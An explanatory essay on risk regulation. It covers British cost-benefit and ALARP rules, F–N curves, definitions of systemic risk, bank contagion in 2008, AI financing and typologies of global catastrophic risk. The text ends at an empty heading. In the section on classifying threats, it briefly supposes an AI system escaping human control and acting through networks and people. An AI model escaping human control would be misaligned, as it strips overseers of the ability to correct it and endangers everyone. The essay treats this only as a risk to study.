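# Threats to Civilisation as a Separate Category of Risk in Regulation

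## How regulation handles ordinary risks

Risk regulation is the part of law and administration that limits dangers to life, health, property and the environment. Practice differs between countries and between agencies of one government, but the basic steps are much the same. Officials estimate how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do, then weigh the cost of precautions against the harm avoided and set limits. Insurers cover some of the remaining losses, and regulators revise the rules when something goes wrong. Most of these dangers are local. When a chemical plant explodes, the rest of society keeps functioning and can help the victims.

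A few dangers, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid, might kill so many people, or break so many of the systems they depend on, that civilisation would not recover. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) proposed a new category for such threats. The question for regulators is whether these risks need their own category or are only larger cases of what existing methods already handle.

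A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads through the links of a system and disables all of it, though researchers dispute the exact definition. *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) contrasts systemic risks with conventional ones, whose probability and damage people can reasonably estimate and which specific measures can control. The ordinary method of regulation developed around conventional risks.

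### Expected loss and the cost of control

The method starts with two estimates for each possible accident: its probability per year and the damage it would do. For common accidents, such as car crashes, analysts estimate the probability from past records. For rare ones, they combine the probabilities of the failures that would cause them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described how this is done for nuclear power stations in a 1992 document. Engineers identify the sequences of failures that could release radioactivity, then estimate how likely each is from the failure rates of similar equipment and the error rates of people doing similar tasks elsewhere. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's damage multiplied by its probability.

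HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a small example. A process at a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The example's money values date from 2003.

| Harm | People | Value per person | Damage in one explosion | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
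| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

An explosion would do about £37 million of harm, but the expected loss is only about £371 a year, or £9,283 over the life of the plant. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the company should spend no more than £9,283 to eliminate the danger.

British law requires more. Under the ALARP rule, a company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) established that the company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE expresses this disproportion as a multiplier and considers a factor above 10 unlikely for a plant like this one, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

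That is still a modest sum for preventing an accident that would kill 20 people, because the accident is unlikely. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the justified spending would rise to about £930,000. HSE notes that some inputs to such calculations may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and it does not accept narrowly failing the cost test as a good reason to leave a measure out.

The largest entry in the table depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, used a figure of £1 million, meaning that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and could expect to prevent one death among them.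 The figure is therefore not a price on any particular person's life. HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer because it thought people would pay extra to avoid them.

The values used in the US are much higher. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using such values at all is a political choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*.

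Analysts also give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, which is called discounting. They divide an amount due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly rate. Under HSE's 2003 figures, the rate is at most 1.5% for health and safety benefits and at least 3.5% for costs. This difference favours safety, and HSE justifies it by saying that people value safety more as they grow richer. At 1.5%, the £9,283 in the example falls to about £7,700. The choice of rate makes a large difference over longer periods. A benefit of £1 million that arrives in 50 years counts as about £475,000 today at 1.5%, but only £179,000 at 3.5%. In its checklist, HSE calls discounting over more than 50 years "problematic" and advises caution when the result weighs against a safety measure.

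### Limits, bands and F–N curves

Cost–benefit analysis by itself sets no ceiling. If an activity earned enough money, it could justify almost any risk to the people next door. HSE therefore combines it with fixed limits and sorts risks into three bands:

- **Intolerable.** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it going.
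- **ALARP.** People tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the operator keeps reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so low that HSE does not usually ask for more, though cheap and practicable improvements remain a duty.

For the risk of death to one person, the intolerable band begins at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. HSE based the limit for workers on existing risks, describing 1 in 1,000 in the 1992 nuclear document as about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Few industries come near this limit (the rate in construction was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000), so in practice regulation relies mostly on the ALARP rule.

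Limits on individual risk can miss large accidents. A plant might pose a tiny risk to each of 10,000 neighbours and still be able to kill them all in one night. To deal with this, regulators use F–N curves, which plot the number of deaths, N, against F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. A regulator then draws a limit line across the graph. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook from the Netherlands, gives the general form:

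F(N) ≤ C / N^α

The constant C sets the height of the line and α sets its slope. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. The higher value builds in an extra aversion to accidents that kill many people.

Britain's line starts from a single point, HSE's view that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore a political judgement about one place that regulators then applied elsewhere. For sites under Britain's rules on major chemical accidents, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, extended the point into a line with a slope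 of 1 and put the edge of the broadly acceptable band a hundred times lower.

The slope makes a large difference for the example plant. Suppose that all 20 of the dead would be neighbours and that no other serious accident could happen at the plant. On the British line, an accident with 20 deaths is intolerable above 1 in 2,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 200,000. The explosion, at 1 in 100,000, falls in the ALARP band. The Dutch line, with a C of 0.001 and a slope of 2, gives a limit of 1 in 400,000, so the same explosion is four times too frequent. Dutch authorities may still permit the plant, but they have to justify exceeding the limit.

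British regulators have wavered on whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE moved towards counting expected deaths without giving extra weight to large accidents, citing research that questioned such weights. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* repeats the view that the test of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Ordinary regulation already accepts that the size of an accident can matter in its own right, which weakens any claim that only a new category could do so.

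Extending the British line to 8 billion deaths, the whole human population, gives a permitted frequency of about 1 in 800 billion per year. However, HSE confines its criterion to major industrial installations and warns that it may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. In the same document, HSE states a broader principle, that society may find some consequences too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood", but attaches no number to it. Its examples of outright bans concern a potent carcinogen and lead glazes for pottery, where the problem was that exposure was hard to control, not that an accident could grow without bound.

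### Insurance and learning

Insurance spreads the losses that precautions don't prevent. *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (van der Heijden, 2019) traces it to merchants in twelfth-century Italy, who learned to trade the risk of a cargo separately from the cargo itself. Industrial states later pooled risks through public pensions, unemployment insurance and health schemes. Renn and colleagues put the failure of a single bank in the same class as a house fire, since deposit insurance and rules on capital can deal with it. All these schemes work because only a few members of the pool suffer losses at a time, and the others can cover them.

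Regulators and industry also learn from accidents. After the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the British chemical industry wrote guidance on where to put control rooms and how to design them. The first version left out several things that a modern risk assessment would cover, and the industry later issued new guidance. Dutch policy on industrial hazards also developed in response to successive accidents, according to TU Delft. The lessons become part of "good practice", which day-to-day regulation relies on more than it relies on calculations. HSE expects companies to follow good practice regardless of their own risk estimates, and it reviews whether the accepted standards are out of date.

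### The record

Renn and colleagues report large falls in deaths from ordinary risks in Germany, which they credit to the combination of insurance and safety regulation. Fatal accidents at work fell by about 90%, from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. Road deaths fell by 83%, from 22,000 in 1972 to 3,700 in 2014. (The paper has "traffic accidents", but numbers this small can only be deaths.) Fatal heart attacks and strokes fell from 109 to 62 per 100,000 people between 1992 and 2002.

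It is harder to say how much of the credit regulation deserves. The figures for deaths at work and on the roads are raw counts, so they don't adjust for changes in the economy. In Britain in 1999/2000, according to HSE figures, a worker in farming, forestry or land-based fishing was about 30 times as likely to die on the job as a worker in services. Deaths at work will therefore fall as people move from farm work to office jobs, even if regulators do nothing. Better medicine also saves people who would once have died of their injuries, and it surely explains much of the fall in deaths from heart attacks.

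The German record does not clearly favour calculation either. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that Germany does not estimate frequencies at all for major chemical hazards. Instead, German authorities choose reference accidents by explicit rules and require a safe distance from them. They leave out larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank.

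Direct evidence on risk governance is limited. Van der Heijden reviewed 133 academic articles on the subject, found only 21 that examined a case in practice, and concluded that there was too little evidence to show whether the approach is desirable. The long decline in deaths is still hard to explain without safety rules. Fewer factory workers could explain some of the fall in workplace deaths, but road deaths also fell, without a similar drop in traffic. The safest conclusion is that rules, insurance, better technology and learning from mistakes together work for accidents that are frequent enough to be counted. Calculations of probability and damage are one part of this, and Germany managed without them at its most dangerous chemical sites.

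### What a risk category does

Regulators divide conventional risks into categories, each of which triggers its own tests, duties, responsible body or budget. Under Britain's chemical rules, for example, the operator of a top-tier site must submit a safety report showing that it has taken all necessary measures against major accidents. An ordinary workshop also owes its workers a duty of care, but it does not have to submit such a report.

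In American law, the category a risk falls under affects the test an agency must meet before regulating it. Van der Heijden describes four levels of evidence that US statutes require before an agency may act. At the lowest, the agency need only show that some risk exists. Higher levels require a risk above a set threshold, then a "significant" risk, and finally an "unreasonable" one, which the agency must prove by comparing costs and benefits. Statutes also differ in how strict the resulting rule may be. Some treat the cost of meeting a standard as irrelevant, while others require the agency to weigh costs directly against benefits. An agency with the same facts about the same substance could therefore be required to act under one statute and lack the power to act under another.

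Categories of this kind have legal force, but many others exist only for analysis. Researchers often separate frequent, minor harms such as car break-ins from rare, severe ones such as terrorist attacks. This distinction helps an agency decide where to look, but it creates no duty and no budget. Pamlin and Armstrong's list of threats is also an analytical category, which may persuade a government but binds nobody. To give such a list legal force, lawmakers would have to specify which risks it covers, who decides, and what that person or body must then do.

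The last point matters because ordinary duties apply to someone who runs something. HSE does not normally make companies consider risks outside their control, or events that nobody could reasonably foresee. It makes some exceptions where the consequences would be very severe, as with an earthquake that could wreck a hazardous site. In the 1992 nuclear document, it required modern plants to withstand all earthquakes except those with a chance below 1 in 10,000 per year. It did not require them to withstand the impact of a large meteorite, which would cause widespread danger whether or not it hit a power station, and it thought it unreasonable to make operators prove that a plant could cope with every imaginable natural event. That is sensible for a power station, but it leaves the meteorite itself outside the operator's duties, and under the ordinary method nobody else is responsible for it.

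## What makes a risk systemic and global

Pamlin and Armstrong grouped threats by how much they could destroy, while other researchers look at how damage spreads. Insurance can cover a house fire because most houses do not burn, but a financial panic can spread from firm to firm until it disables the system that would have paid for the recovery. Renn and colleagues treat systemic risks as a separate class for this reason. Their main examples are the financial crisis that began in 2007, climate change, and international tensions that could lead to a third world war.

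### Earlier definitions

In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took the term "systemic risk" from finance and gave it a much wider meaning. Its report *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* applies the term to risks that affect "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. The report covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety. The OECD did not say how large an impact must be to count, how many people make up a "society", or how heavily they must depend on the system. Renn and colleagues raise these questions and see no plausible way to answer them. Limn's essay *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* argues that such a broad concept produces diffuse anxiety about an unspecified catastrophe.

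Kaufman and Scott (2003) gave a narrower definition in *What Is Systemic Risk*, an article about banking. They described systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", with most of the parts failing together. Renn and colleagues point out that this definition also fits the death of an animal, the bankruptcy of a single firm and a lit match. The bankruptcy is the most awkward of these examples, because economists wanted the term to distinguish the failure of one bank from the failure of the banking system.

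The criticism of that sentence is fair, but Kaufman and Scott went further. They called the term ambiguous and found that economists used it for different things. Some meant a single large shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others meant a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on its debt to Bank C. Still others meant a panic that can spread between banks that owe each other nothing. When one bank suffers a loss, investors worry about any bank with similar loans and withdraw their money before they find out which banks are sound. The remedies also differ, since limits on lending between banks can break a chain of defaults but do little to calm investors who are withdrawing from every bank at once.

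After the crisis, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which parts of the financial system were systemically important. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the "real economy", meaning production and jobs outside finance.

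Renn and colleagues object that nobody has specified what counts as serious harm or how to recognise the potential for it in advance. The IMF, BIS and FSB deliberately left room for judgement, warning that very specific criteria would help firms game the system and that a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic firms could cause regulators to overlook threats. Renn and colleagues also think that a definition confined to finance hides the links between finance and other systems, but this objection matters less for a document written for finance ministers.

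### Four properties and a mechanism

Renn and colleagues do not offer a one-sentence replacement. They start from their examples and pick out four properties that systemic risks share:

- They are global.
- Their causes are highly interconnected.
- Effects are out of proportion to causes, often with tipping points that nobody can locate in advance.
- Chance plays a part, so more than one future is possible.

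The last three properties also fit a chemical plant. Its pipes and valves are interconnected, a reaction can run out of control once it passes a certain temperature, and luck affects whether anyone notices in time. Only the first clearly excludes the plant, but it also excludes a banking crisis confined to one country, so a national regulator could not use the list as it stands. The IMF, BIS and FSB, by contrast, accept that a firm can be systemically important at a local, national or international level.

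Renn and colleagues use an example from physics to explain why systemic risks have these properties. When a liquid is heated from below, its molecules at first move without any large-scale pattern. Above a certain level of heating, their many small movements form rolling hexagonal cells, which then guide how the molecules move. The heating is an outside condition that changes slowly. Near the threshold, the old state becomes unstable, and a random fluctuation can decide which new pattern forms. Physicists call this point a bifurcation.

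In an economy, millions of decisions to buy, lend and save produce a few global variables, such as interest rates, which influence the next round of decisions. Renn and colleagues also cite Saam's 1999 simulation of military coups in Thailand. Each simulated person favours either democracy or military rule, and their chance of switching depends on other people's attitudes and on shared conditions. The chance of regime change depends on how attitudes are distributed. The simulation produced stable periods interrupted by successful and failed coups, much like Thailand's history.

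This is modest support, because a model can reproduce a pattern for the wrong reasons. Social scientists cannot derive a society's behaviour from known laws, as physicists can for simple systems, and people, unlike molecules, react to predictions about themselves. Renn and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and do not expect such models to give detailed forecasts. The models are more useful for finding which conditions make a system unstable.

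### How a panic spreads

An example shows how a bank can tip from one state to another. Suppose a bank owes £1 million to each of 100 short-term creditors. It has £20 million in cash and £90 million in loans to businesses, so its assets exceed its debts by £10 million. The borrowers will repay in full if the bank keeps the loans, but the bank can sell them now only at a 20% discount.

The bank can repay the first 20 creditors who want their money back from its cash. After that, it must sell £1.25 million of loans to raise each £1 million, which costs it £250,000 every time. It can survive 60 withdrawals. The 61st leaves it with debts greater than its remaining assets, although none of its borrowers has missed a payment. In general, if *d* is the discount, the bank can survive this many withdrawals:

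20 + 10(1 − *d*) / *d*

If only this bank needs to sell, others may buy its loans at a small discount, but the discount grows if many banks sell at the same time. At a 50% discount, the bank can survive only 30 withdrawals. Each creditor therefore has more reason to withdraw early, and each withdrawal forces more sales, which push prices down further. The price of loans is a global variable in Renn and colleagues' sense, because many small decisions set it and it then shapes those decisions.

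Deposit insurance works against a run on one bank because insured depositors have no reason to hurry, and the insurer can draw on contributions from all the other banks. Those contributions are much less help when most banks are in trouble together. Many short-term creditors also have no insurance. Hal Scott, in *Connectedness and Contagion*, put such debts in the American financial system at $7.4 trillion to $8.2 trillion, with 60% of them outside banks. (Hal Scott is not the Scott who wrote with Kaufman.)

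Before 2008, the evidence suggested that chains of defaults between banks were less dangerous than people feared. Kaufman and Scott discuss the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the US. Nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits there or had lent it money. The government protected all creditors, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff then calculated that, without that protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss rate, and none would have if they had lost 10 cents.

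A simulation by Furfine, using data from early 1998, gave a similar result. If the largest borrower in the American market for overnight loans between banks had failed and its lenders had lost 40% of their money, between two and six other banks would have become insolvent. These banks held less than 1% of all bank assets. At a loss rate of 5%, no other bank would have failed. Both calculations cover only losses from direct debts and leave out the falling prices and frightened creditors in the example above.

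### The crisis of 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. In Harvard Law School's *Containing Contagion*, Hal Scott argues that the main danger was contagion, an indiscriminate run by short-term creditors that can ruin institutions that were solvent before it began. It spread rapidly when investors pulled out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many people treat like bank accounts. Many people expected a chain reaction in which the insurer AIG would fail next and bring down Goldman Sachs, but Scott argues that the data do not support this account.

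Because the US government rescued AIG, nobody saw what its failure would have done, so Scott's case against the chain reaction rests partly on calculation. Other research also suggests that the strength of each bank mattered less than regulators might hope. *Capital, Contagion, And Financial Crises* (Tabor and Zhang, 2020) found that the panic after Lehman's collapse hit some banks with more capital and cash harder. How closely a bank's market value moved with those of other banks was a much better predictor. Capital rules for individual banks can therefore leave a shared weakness in place.

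The failure of a single bank is a conventional risk because an insurer can use past failures to estimate how often it happens and charge each bank accordingly. Contagion is not a conventional risk, because the danger to a bank in a panic depends on what thousands of creditors believe about other banks, and those beliefs can change in a day.

Renn and colleagues argue that slower changes had already made the system unstable. Globalisation had linked financial firms more tightly and left national regulators with less control over them. Private debt had grown for decades, and rising inequality had increased the demand for credit. They found no good evidence that public debt played a similar part. They argue that by 2008 the system had reached a bifurcation point, where it could either continue much as before or break down, and that the hurried dealings that ended in Lehman's bankruptcy were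 a chance event that helped determine the outcome.

The claim about instability has some support from the IMF, BIS and FSB, which concluded that in a weak economy, the failure of even a relatively unimportant firm can trigger a general loss of confidence. It is harder to show that chance decided the outcome, because there was only one crisis. If Lehman had found a buyer, the system might have recovered, or another failure might have set off the same panic a month later.

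Regulators can act on the first claim without settling this. They can track private debt even if they can't predict which firm will fail. Macroprudential rules, which protect the whole financial system and not only each bank, work in a similar way. Experience is a poor guide because every year of rising debt without a crisis looks like evidence that the debt is safe.

### Who decides what is catastrophic

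Many systems pass through tipping points without disaster, and Renn and colleagues think that some such changes, including the move to a less environmentally damaging economy, are necessary. They therefore need a way to distinguish catastrophic futures from others, and they leave that judgement to whoever faces the risk.

Renn and colleagues use coral reefs as an example. Some people would accept a world without reefs in return for faster economic growth, while others would not give up the reefs for any amount of growth. Economists say that the second group has lexicographic preferences. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. Similarly, these people first consider whether a future includes the catastrophe, here the loss of the reefs, and compare incomes only between futures that are the same in that respect. Renn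 and colleagues insist that such people are neither irrational nor badly informed.

On this account, a risk is systemic for anyone who expects a global system to reach a bifurcation point and regards at least one of the likely outcomes as a catastrophe. A threat to reefs can therefore be systemic for a diver who loves them but not for an investor who is indifferent to them. Renn and colleagues accept that the classification varies between people in this way, but say that the distinction still matters for research and decisions.

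A regulator could not apply this definition directly, because companies and courts would need to know whose preferences counted. A legislature could solve that problem by listing the outcomes it considers catastrophic, such as a given number of deaths or the loss of electricity across a country for a month. British ministers did something similar when they judged the danger at Canvey Island to be just tolerable. But the law would then rest on the list rather than the definition, and politicians would have to answer the question that Renn and colleagues put to the OECD about how large an impact must be.

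A more serious flaw is that the definition depends on belief. Under it, a regulator who was confident in 2006 that no crisis was coming would have faced no systemic risk, even as the danger grew. Lawmakers could instead ask what a panel of experts considers possible. But the experts would often disagree, since by Renn and colleagues' own account nobody can list all the relevant futures at a bifurcation point.

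Another problem is that the coral reef example compares futures as if each were certain, while regulators choose between probabilities. Most people would not sell their lives at any price, yet they accept slightly higher risks of death for money or convenience, and the value of a statistical life measures those choices. If the strict ranking also applied to probabilities, a regulator would have to prefer any measure that cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in a million to 0.999 in a million, whatever it cost. Another tiny reduction would almost always be available, so no money would be left for road safety or hospitals. A workable rule would need a probability below which ordinary trade-offs apply, and Renn and colleagues do not provide one.

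The economist John Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, wanted a clear definition for a different reason, which was to limit bailouts. If a firm's failure did not meet the definition, the government would have no grounds for rescuing it. A definition based on what the decision-maker considers catastrophic sets no such limit, because a minister can always call the collapse of a large bank a catastrophe. The IMF, BIS and FSB also rely on judgement, but they tie it to things other people can check: the firm's size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system.

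### Global systemic risk

Researchers at Princeton have tried to define systemic risk without relying on anyone's preferences. Their talk *Global Systemic Risk* (2022) defines it as the risk of a systemic collapse, which must meet three conditions. An event must critically impair the system's ability to perform its core function. The damage must persist after its cause has gone, a property known as hysteresis. The main cause must lie inside the system, even if an outside shock sets off the collapse.

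For example, ash from a volcanic eruption in Iceland in 2010 stopped flights over Europe for six days and affected businesses worldwide, from fashion houses to electronics companies (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Q&A*, 2016). The effects were global but did not amount to a collapse, because flights soon resumed. The 2008 financial crisis is a less clear case, because governments intervened before anyone could find out whether the financial system would have recovered by itself.

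These conditions are easier to check than a preference, but mostly only after the event. A regulator cannot observe in advance whether damage will be hard to undo. Experts may also disagree about the core function of the world's food system, or about whether a collapse came mainly from a drought or from a lack of reserves. An asteroid that killed most people directly would not qualify, because the cause would come from outside the system.

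*The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), by the Princeton sociologist Miguel Centeno and others, defines the global system as the set of tightly linked interactions that keep information, money, goods, services and people moving. The group worries mainly that the pursuit of efficiency has made this system fragile. Companies that receive parts just in time and keep few spares save money in normal years but have little to fall back on when deliveries stop. The paper bases its argument on studies of trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health.

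The group also stresses how quickly complexity grows. Among 100 actors there are 4,950 possible pairs and more than 10^30 possible groups, so nobody can list every way in which a large system might fail. This is not evidence that failure is likely, since most of those groups never interact in any way that matters. Links also help people to recover, as when a country imports grain after a bad harvest. Because the same links can make small local shocks easier to absorb and let large ones travel further, their number alone is a poor measure of risk.

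### Borrowing for AI

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of the AI boom "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. The Bank expects these links to make stress more likely to spread from one area to another, and it sees a greater risk that several weak points will fail together. Those weak points include heavy government debts and hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies. More firms also rely on the same AI technologies and suppliers, so one fault could disrupt many of them even if they owed each other no money.

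The Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts their total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. So far, the Bank has found only limited spillovers between markets, and it considers the British financial system resilient.

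The IMF, BIS and FSB definition of systemic risk excludes losses of wealth that leave financial services working, so a fall in AI share prices would not by itself be systemic. It would become systemic if, for example, hedge funds had to sell government bonds to cover their losses, bond markets stopped working, and banks stopped lending to sound businesses. That could cause a deep recession, but the Bank does not suggest that civilisation would fail to recover from it. A legal category based only on how harm spreads would include many crises of this size unless lawmakers also set a minimum level of damage.

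## Sorting threats by size, by mechanism or by weak points

Threats to civilisation are defined by how much damage they could do, while global systemic risks are defined by how the damage spreads. Some dangers are both, but others are only one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, point out that research on global systemic risk also covers worldwide harm that may be only economic.

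One way to tell how a danger spreads is to imagine that countries had no contact with each other. Dust from a large asteroid impact would still darken the sky everywhere, but a banking crisis would stay where it began. The table applies this test to some hard cases.

| | Spreads through human systems | Would reach everyone anyway, or stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **Could end civilisation** | Engineered pandemic; loss of control over AI | Large asteroid; nuclear war followed by famine |
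| **Probably could not do so by itself** | Banking crisis; slow ecological decline | Explosion at a chemical plant |

Neither category contains the other, because a law on systemic risk would leave out the asteroid and a law on threats to civilisation would leave out the banking crisis.

The other placements are less certain. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years, so crops would fail even in countries with no links to the combatants. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the US and Russia. A model by Reisner and colleagues produced less soot and milder effects, so researchers still disagree about both the row and the column.

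An engineered virus would travel with people, and would threaten civilisation mainly if so many workers fell ill or stayed at home that supplies of food, water and power broke down. An AI system that escaped human control would also have to act through computer networks, companies and people, but experts disagree about how likely this is. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

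Ecological decline is the hardest threat to classify. Trade can spread the damage, because demand in one country can strip forests and fisheries in another. Kareiva and Carranza noted in 2018 that scientists were increasingly sceptical of the evidence that losing species threatens humanity's existence. But poor soils and depleted fish stocks could leave a society too weak to survive another shock, and a table that lists threats separately cannot show this.

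### Drawing a line by size

Bostrom and Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, arranged risks in a grid by how many people they affect and how badly. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objected that one side of the grid ran from "personal" through "global" to "transgenerational", which mixes space with time. The grid has no cell for an inherited mutation that affects one family for many generations. Torres instead uses three scales: how severe the harm is, how many people suffer it at one time, and how long it lasts. On these scales, a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be as bad as extinction even if people survived it, because nobody would ever recover from it.

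A law that sorts threats by size would need numerical thresholds as well as scales. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists several thresholds for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation proposed a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today, and in 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter.

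Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by one count and as many as 20 million by another, so it may or may not pass the lowest threshold of 10 million deaths. The 1918 influenza may have killed 100 million, but this was only 5.4% of the people then alive, and civilisation recovered. Ten million deaths is therefore too low a threshold for identifying threats to civilisation. The higher thresholds exclude every pandemic since 1900 and both world wars.

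Sundaram and Mani call the figures of 10 million and 10% arbitrary. This objection isn't decisive, because Britain's limit for industrial accidents also began as a judgement about one place. A bigger problem is that nobody can count the deaths from a disaster that hasn't happened. To judge whether a threat could kill a tenth of humanity, officials need to know how it would reach so many people.

### How the global system adds to the danger

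Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, try to combine the study of worst outcomes with the study of how harm spreads. They treat the world's economies, governments and societies as a single global system and describe four ways it contributes to catastrophes.

Building dangerous things often benefits those who do it, and this creates hazards. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date. Each has reasons to continue, although everyone shares the danger.

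The system also makes societies more vulnerable. Countries depend more on each other, a few grain species and a few companies supply much of the world's food, and most people now rely on technology to survive. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but it also makes it possible for all of them to fall at once.

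Suppose that each of 100 loose ladders has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in a year, while the tied bundle has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The rope cuts the expected number of fallen ladders from one a year to 0.1. A regulator who looked only at expected loss would therefore recommend the rope, even though it raises the chance of losing all 100 ladders in the same year from almost zero to 1 in 1,000.

The system can amplify a shock. In 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Governments can also make a shock worse by trying to protect themselves. If they restrict food exports after a sudden price rise, prices usually rise further.

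The last contribution is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. Survivors of a collapse might also struggle to rebuild industry, because earlier generations have used most of the easy-to-reach fossil fuels.

On this account, the columns of the table above overlap. An asteroid comes from outside the global system, but the number of people it kills depends partly on whether food supplies last. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that people face one "global catastrophic risk – not risks", to which asteroids, weapons and fragile supply chains all contribute. If so, a law that lists separate threats leaves out part of the danger.

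The framework gives no estimate of how large that part is. Arnscheidt and colleagues give reasons to think that the world has become more vulnerable, but they do not measure the change. The *Ever Given* shows that a minor accident can be expensive, but extending that to the end of civilisation is an inference. Arnscheidt and colleagues also acknowledge that talk of a single system can hide how much more some people and institutions contribute to the danger than others.

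### Following one threat through its parts

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) offer a more practical way to trace a disaster, breaking each threat into three parts: the critical system that fails, the means by which the failure spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is any system or process whose disruption could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They list 45, from organs of the body to food supply.

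Suppose a virus escapes from a research laboratory. It first damages systems inside the body, such as the lungs, and then strains the health service as hospitals fill up. The virus spreads by copying itself, and air travellers carry it between continents.

Prevention can fail at several levels. A laboratory technician may make a mistake or misjudge the danger. The laboratory may have too few staff or reward quick results over careful work. International monitoring may be too weak to catch the problem.

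A similar virus that jumped from farm animals would attack the same systems and spread in the same way. The only difference would be that prevention failed because veterinary checks had too little money, rather than because of a laboratory accident. Hospitals can therefore prepare for both viruses in the same way, but inspectors have to look in different places.

Avin and colleagues mapped eight threats onto critical systems and means of spread. They left out failures of prevention because including them would split each threat into many finer scenarios. They based the entries on their own judgement of which systems each threat would most likely damage. The map is useful for finding overlaps between threats, but it can't show which threat is most urgent.

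### Weak points and slow collapse

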